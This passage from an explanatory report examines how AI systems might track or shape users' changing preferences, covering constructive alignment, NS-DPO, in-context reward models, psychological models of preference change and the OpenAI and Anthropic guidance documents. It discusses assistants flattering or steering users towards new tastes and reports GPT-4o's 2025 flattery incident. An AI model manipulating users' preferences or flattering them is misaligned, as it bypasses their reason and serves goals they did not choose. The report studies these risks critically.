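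Role standards are less helpful for a general assistant, which may act as trainer, librarian and friend in one afternoon. People also disagree about what familiar roles allow. Some would want a doctor to insist on a healthier diet, while others would want her to state the risks once and drop the subject. The standards also come from people whose views will change, partly through using AI, so any agreement would need revising. Still, people can read an agreed standard and argue about it, which is an advantage over an inferred reward function.

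### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran keep preferences at the centre but treat their development as something to govern. They argue that a system people use for years will influence them whatever its developers intend, so developers should decide what kinds of influence to permit. Their proposal, constructive alignment, separates the person's preferences from her beliefs, and the system's actions from the way it presents information and options. The system tries to improve her well-being over the whole course of her life with it, subject to five constraints:

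| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system must not cause too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values. |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with how things went. |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences must not move too far from where a baseline policy would have taken them. |
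| Epistemic integrity | The factual errors behind her preferences must not be expected to grow. |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open. |

Separating beliefs from preferences is an improvement on treating them as one state of mind. If the conspiracy theories are false, epistemic integrity forbids the system from convincing Bob of them, however much he would enjoy believing them. It does not forbid Diana's trainer from nudging her. In the case of Alice, who eats badly and is content, the assistant would violate this constraint by persuading her that fast food is harmless, but not by leading her to care less about her health while she understands the risks.

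Some of the other constraints offer less protection than they seem to. Reflective endorsement relies on the person's judgment after their preferences have changed, so Bob the conspiracy theorist would pass it. An assistant can achieve inner coherence in the wrong way. Alice's wish for fast food conflicts with her commitment to her health, and the assistant could remove the conflict by weakening either one. Kanwal and Tran suggest adjusting lesser goals to fit deeper commitments, but their formula measures only how much the two disagree.

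#### How much influence is too much?

Bounded influence has the most detailed formula. Let π be the system's policy and π₀ the baseline. At each step t, the system's influence is the distance d between the person's expected preferences under the two policies, and the total must stay within a budget B:

Σ d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀]) ≤ B

Kanwal and Tran intend a second rule to limit the speed of change, but it caps how far the person may be from the baseline at each step. Someone who moves 0.3 units in a day reaches the same maximum distance as someone who takes a year to do so. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the distance grows from one step to the next.

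The budget has a different problem, because it counts a change again at every step, even after the change has stopped. If a service leads a listener to enjoy opera, and this keeps her 0.1 units from the baseline, the service will use up a budget of 5 in 50 steps without changing her any further. The formula also compares averages, so it could register no influence from a system that was equally likely to push a person towards either of two opposite extremes, because her expected preferences could stay the same. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this influence, since it compares the full range of paths her preferences might take.

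Developers could repair these formulas, but choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. A tutor changes a pupil a great deal, so the second baseline would permit far more influence than the first, and whoever picks the baseline decides how much change is normal.

#### Who judges a good life?

One objection to the framework is that it puts developers in charge of other people's characters. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where a person's existing path involves serious harm, such as addiction, violence or discrimination, and say that a system may have to intervene in such cases to preserve the person's agency. They compare this with public health and moral education, which shape preferences on purpose. But schools and health services usually answer to parents,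 courts or voters. A company that retrains its assistant to give users better values may answer only to its shareholders, and its users may never learn which values it considered better.

Kanwal and Tran reply that influence is unavoidable, so if developers refuse to think about it, whatever the system happens to optimise will determine its direction. This is a good argument against pretending that a feed or a chatbot is neutral, but it does not show that developers have the authority to steer users. A developer can measure a system's influence and limit its size without deciding what anyone should want, just as a government can set a speed limit without choosing where drivers go. Deciding that a user's values need correcting requires a judgment about how she should live. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their framework cannot supply this judgment, because it does not determine which changes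 count as improvements.

Users can help decide which of their preferences a system should serve. A person can have preferences about how her preferences change, and Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score those changes directly, which DR-MDPs do not yet allow. Alice could then tell her assistant how to handle a change of mind as well as what to order. Her earlier instruction would still restrict what she could do after her preferences changed, so it matters how strict it is. If she had asked the assistant to wait a day before lifting its ban on fast food, a passing craving would not undo her plan, and a lasting change of mind would take effect a day later.

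## Can training methods keep up with changing preferences?

The simplest way to keep up with changing preferences is to collect new judgments and retrain the model. This works if preferences change little between rounds of training. Suppose 2% of users change their minds about the length of answers each month, and none change back. If a developer takes three months to turn new judgments into a model and replaces that model six months after release, it will be out of date for about 6% of users when it is released and 17% when it is replaced. More frequent retraining would lower these figures, but Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, call retraining costly and slow, partly because it requires new data each time.

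The developer must also decide how many of the old judgments to keep. If all of them stay, outdated judgments may outnumber new ones, but discarding them all would lose many that are still accurate. For example, people who change their minds about how long answers should be still want correct arithmetic.

### Giving older judgments less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a compromise called non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO). It keeps every comparison but gives older ones less weight:

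Loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ(h)

h = λ · log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) − λ · log(π(b|x) / π_ref(b|x))

Here t is the time step at which a person chose answer a over answer b, and T is the current step. The number h is the lead that the language model gives to the chosen answer, and σ(h) = 1/(1 + exp(−h)) turns that lead into a Bradley-Terry probability. If γ is 1, this is ordinary DPO. If γ is 0.95, the latest comparison has a weight of 1, one from ten steps earlier has 0.60, and one from 50 steps earlier has 0.08.

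With γ = 0.95 and one comparison per step, the weights over a long history add up to 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, however much data the developer has. By the standard formula for effective sample size, (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), the estimate is about as precise as one from 39 equally weighted comparisons. The effective sample size is higher than the total weight because the many old comparisons still add some information.

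A lower γ makes the estimate respond to change sooner but also makes it noisier. The table uses the earlier example of a person who chose long answers 90% of the time for 50 choices and then 10% of the time. The last column shows how uncertain the estimate would be after 100 choices if her preference had never changed.

| γ | Choices after the reversal before the estimate changes sign, on average | Standard error if her preference never changed |
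|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 51 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.11 |

Son and colleagues derive a formula for choosing γ:

γ = 1 − √(B / (d · T))

B is how far people's true preferences move in total, and d is the number of features the model uses to score answers. In the simplest test, with 8 features and 100 steps, preferences move about 3.1 units, so γ should be about 0.94. But to choose γ this way, a developer would need to know how much preferences had changed before measuring them. Allowing for change also requires more data. Halving the guaranteed limit on error takes 16 times as many comparisons, versus four times as many for standard methods that assume fixed preferences.

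In that test, the value of γ mattered little. Accuracy stayed above 80% for values from 0.5 to 0.97, although the task was easier because preferences had stopped changing for the last 34 steps. The researchers then trained a version of Llama 2, a language model, on labels that changed over time. In one test, the labels initially reflected Americans' answers to survey questions, then gradually shifted to the answers of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final labels, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored dates. In another test, one reward model supplied the early labels and a different one supplied the later labels. NS-DPO's advantage reached about 20 percentage points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. NS-DPO did as well as DPO when preferences did not change.

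None of these tests involved a person changing her mind. The tests also used the latest labels as the correct answers, so they could not show whether newer judgments deserve more trust. Son and colleagues acknowledge that future users will get a model fitted to past preferences. Without further updates, that model could still produce reward lock-in.

### Adapting from a few recent choices

A reward model that could work out someone's preferences from her last few choices would not need retraining when those preferences change. Sun and colleagues try to build one with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Transformers can learn a task from examples in their input (in-context learning). Sun and colleagues train theirs on many people's choices, then give it a few of a new person's choices and have it predict her next one.

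One paper proves that a simplified transformer will mispredict some new people if the examples show only which option each person chose, even with unlimited examples. It concludes that such choices do not contain enough information. The proof does not support that conclusion, because it covers only a one-layer model that combines examples in a fixed, linear way. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can recover the same kind of reward function from enough choices, since how often a person picks an option shows how strongly she prefers it.

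Response times do help the simplified model, however. Sun and colleagues assume that a person gathers noisy evidence for each option until she has enough to decide, so she decides faster when one option is much better. Under this assumption,

difference in reward = ½ · (average choice / average response time)

where a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. If she picks the first option 90% of the time, her average choice is 0.8. With an average response time of 0.18, in the model's units, the difference is about 2.2, the same as the Bradley-Terry estimate.

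For simulated people unlike those in the training data, using response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, from 69.4% to 87.5%. On data from 42 real people choosing between foods, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples from each new group. These experiments tested adaptation to new people, not to one person whose preferences change. The theory also averages choices and response times over several people with the same reward function, and one person's response times would be much noisier.

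*ARF-RLHF* (Zhang, 2025) infers satisfaction from the sentiment of users' replies and keeps updating a reward model to match. Zhang reports that it tracks "preference shifts", but these are switches between datasets every 500 steps, for example from general instructions to school mathematics. The results show that the model can adapt to new training data, but not that it can follow changes in a person's preferences.

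### When the latest choices are a poor guide

All these methods treat recent choices as the best evidence of what a person wants now. Suppose a user who has always preferred long answers starts choosing short ones. She may have decided that she learns more from them, she may be working late and too tired to read, or the assistant may have been flattering her whenever she chose one. If γ is 0.95, the estimate will change sign after about 13 choices in all three cases.

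Raising γ helps if she is tired, because she will probably have rested before the estimate moves far. It does not help if flattery has permanently changed her taste, because the system will still adopt the new preference, only later. Raising γ also delays the system's response just as much when she has thought a change through. Lowering γ could strengthen the system's influence on her, because the system would sooner start giving her more of what it had led her to like.

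Response times do not solve the problem either. If tiredness makes her take twice as long over every choice, Sun and colleagues' formula will halve the estimated strength of all her preferences. A system could still treat a sudden slowdown as a warning that she is tired. Zhang's measure is more vulnerable to flattery, because a flattered user may reply more warmly. The kidney study had the same difficulty, since a change in people's moral views, strategy or attention could have explained their choices.

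### Modelling why preferences change

Another approach is to include the causes of preference change in the model. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) does this for recommender systems, using three effects from psychology. In the table, p is a user's current preference, v is the item she sees, p₀ is her usual preference, and g is the speed of change.

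| Effect | Change in her preference at each step | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure: people come to like what they see often | g · (v − p) | Her taste moves towards whatever the system shows. |
| Operant conditioning: people return to what was better than they expected | Towards v after a good surprise, away from it after a bad one | Her ratings rise and fall in cycles. |
| Hedonic adaptation: people's enjoyment returns to its usual level | g · (p₀ − p) | Her taste returns to where it was, whatever the system shows. |

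Suppose a listener's taste for opera starts at 0, opera has a value of 1, and g is 0.1. Under mere exposure, ten recommendations raise her taste to 0.65. If the recommendations then stop, her taste stays there under mere exposure but falls to 0.23 after ten more steps under hedonic adaptation at the same speed. A service could therefore pause its recommendations to get evidence about which effect is changing her taste.

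The psychological evidence comes mostly from short experiments. In one, people's ratings of a product's shape rose by 0.2 points out of 7 each time they saw it. In another, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second and the end of the first minute. Curmei and colleagues did not test their models on real users, and they know of no psychological evidence for the cycles that their version of operant conditioning predicts.

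Their simulations also show a problem with common measures of success. One recommender offered only items in the direction the user's taste was already moving. Under mere exposure, this made her taste change faster, and both her engagement and the variety of what she consumed were higher than with a standard recommender. A company that checked only those two measures would count this as an improvement.

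### Values across a society

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. In the simplest version, a person's values V move towards E, the values that work best in current social conditions. They also move towards M, the assistant's estimate of her values, which is based on her past:

change in V = w · (E − V) + α · (M − V)

change in M = k · (V − M)

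The number w is how fast she learns from the society around her, α is the strength of the assistant's influence, and k is how fast the assistant updates its estimate. If E moves at a steady speed s, her values end up trailing it by

s · (α + k) / (k · w)

With the researchers' default settings (w = 0.05, α = k = 0.1 and s = 0.002), she trails by 0.08, twice as far as she would without an assistant. If the assistant updated five times as fast, she would trail by 0.048. In the default case, the assistant's estimate is only 0.02 behind her own values. It therefore seems to understand her well and she has little reason to stop using it, a situation Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap.

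The delay can slow change across society if institutions also respond to people's values. For example, if institutions adapt as fast as individuals learn, adding the assistants slows society's change from half to a third of the speed that outside pressures alone would produce.

The proof that stronger influence always makes the delay worse relies on the model's assumption that the assistant can only pull people towards their past. An assistant that told people about new conditions might help them adapt faster.

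One proposed remedy is to weaken the assistant's influence and speed up its updates whenever a person's values are far from E, the values that are best for their community. In a simulated social upheaval, weakening the influence alone left the assistant with an outdated estimate of the person's values, and it later pulled the person back toward them. Speeding up the updates as well avoided this. But to measure the distance to E, a developer would first have to decide which values are best for each community, and people disagree about that.

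### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers can also give a model written guidance about how to treat changes of mind. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Under the reorganised spec, models should consider both what a user wants immediately and how she might respond to more information or time to think. For example, a model can point out that she may regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision she has made, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

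One example in the Spec resembles Alice's request about unhealthy food. A user asks the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse, and later requests a chocolate cake. The model should ask whether she wants to make an exception, and order the cake if she says yes. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, it should not ask, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly, with an instruction that takes real effort to undo.

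OpenAI also limits what a model may infer about a user. Her feedback can show what style she likes, but the model should not slant its answers towards what it thinks she wants to hear. When it helps her compare job offers, it may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows that it is doing so and lets her correct it (Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026)). This helps guard against outdated preferences, because she can say that she no longer cares about predictable hours.

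OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for this restraint. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes a person's immediate desires from her deeper goals and long-term wellbeing. Under the constitution, the kinds of reliance on Claude that she would endorse on reflection are acceptable, and Claude should not influence people in ways that bypass their reason.

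These documents state aims, and models do not always meet them. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Model Spec prohibited this, as *SpecEval* (2025) notes. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own. The prompts were short, everyday conversations, so the tests did little to measure influence that builds up over months. The tests also predate the October version of the Spec, which OpenAI said its models did not yet fully reflect (CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*).

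### Asking people about the change

A system can also ask a person whether she has changed her mind, and why. If she says she switched to short answers because the long ones contained mistakes, someone can check whether they did. If she is right, she learned something, and the system should give less weight to her earlier choices. If she says she was just tired, the system can ignore the choices she made while tired. Asking again the next day might reveal tiredness she had not noticed.

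Her answer is weaker evidence about influence, because if flattery gave her a taste for short answers, she may sincerely endorse that taste and give a sensible reason for it, such as saving time. Pettigrew's stricter test would require her approval beforehand as well, but a developer cannot ask in advance about changes that nobody foresaw. A randomised trial could show that flattery changed people's choices on average, but not whether this user would have changed anyway.

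A user who does not care about length might also give a reason to be polite, and that reason would be another non-attitude. Endorsement does not guarantee consistency either, since two of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students each stood by both of their contradictory answers.

Asking a user about her preferences can affect her answer, since "Are you sure?" may suggest that she has made a mistake. Frequent questions would annoy her. In OpenAI's example about sweets, the model asks only when a request conflicts with an earlier instruction. An assistant could apply a similar rule to preferences it has inferred, asking once when recent choices reverse its estimate. It could show her a few old and new choices and let her answer "no preference" or "just for now". If she had recently been choosing short answers and said "just for now", it could keep its answers short that evening without changing its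 long-term estimate.
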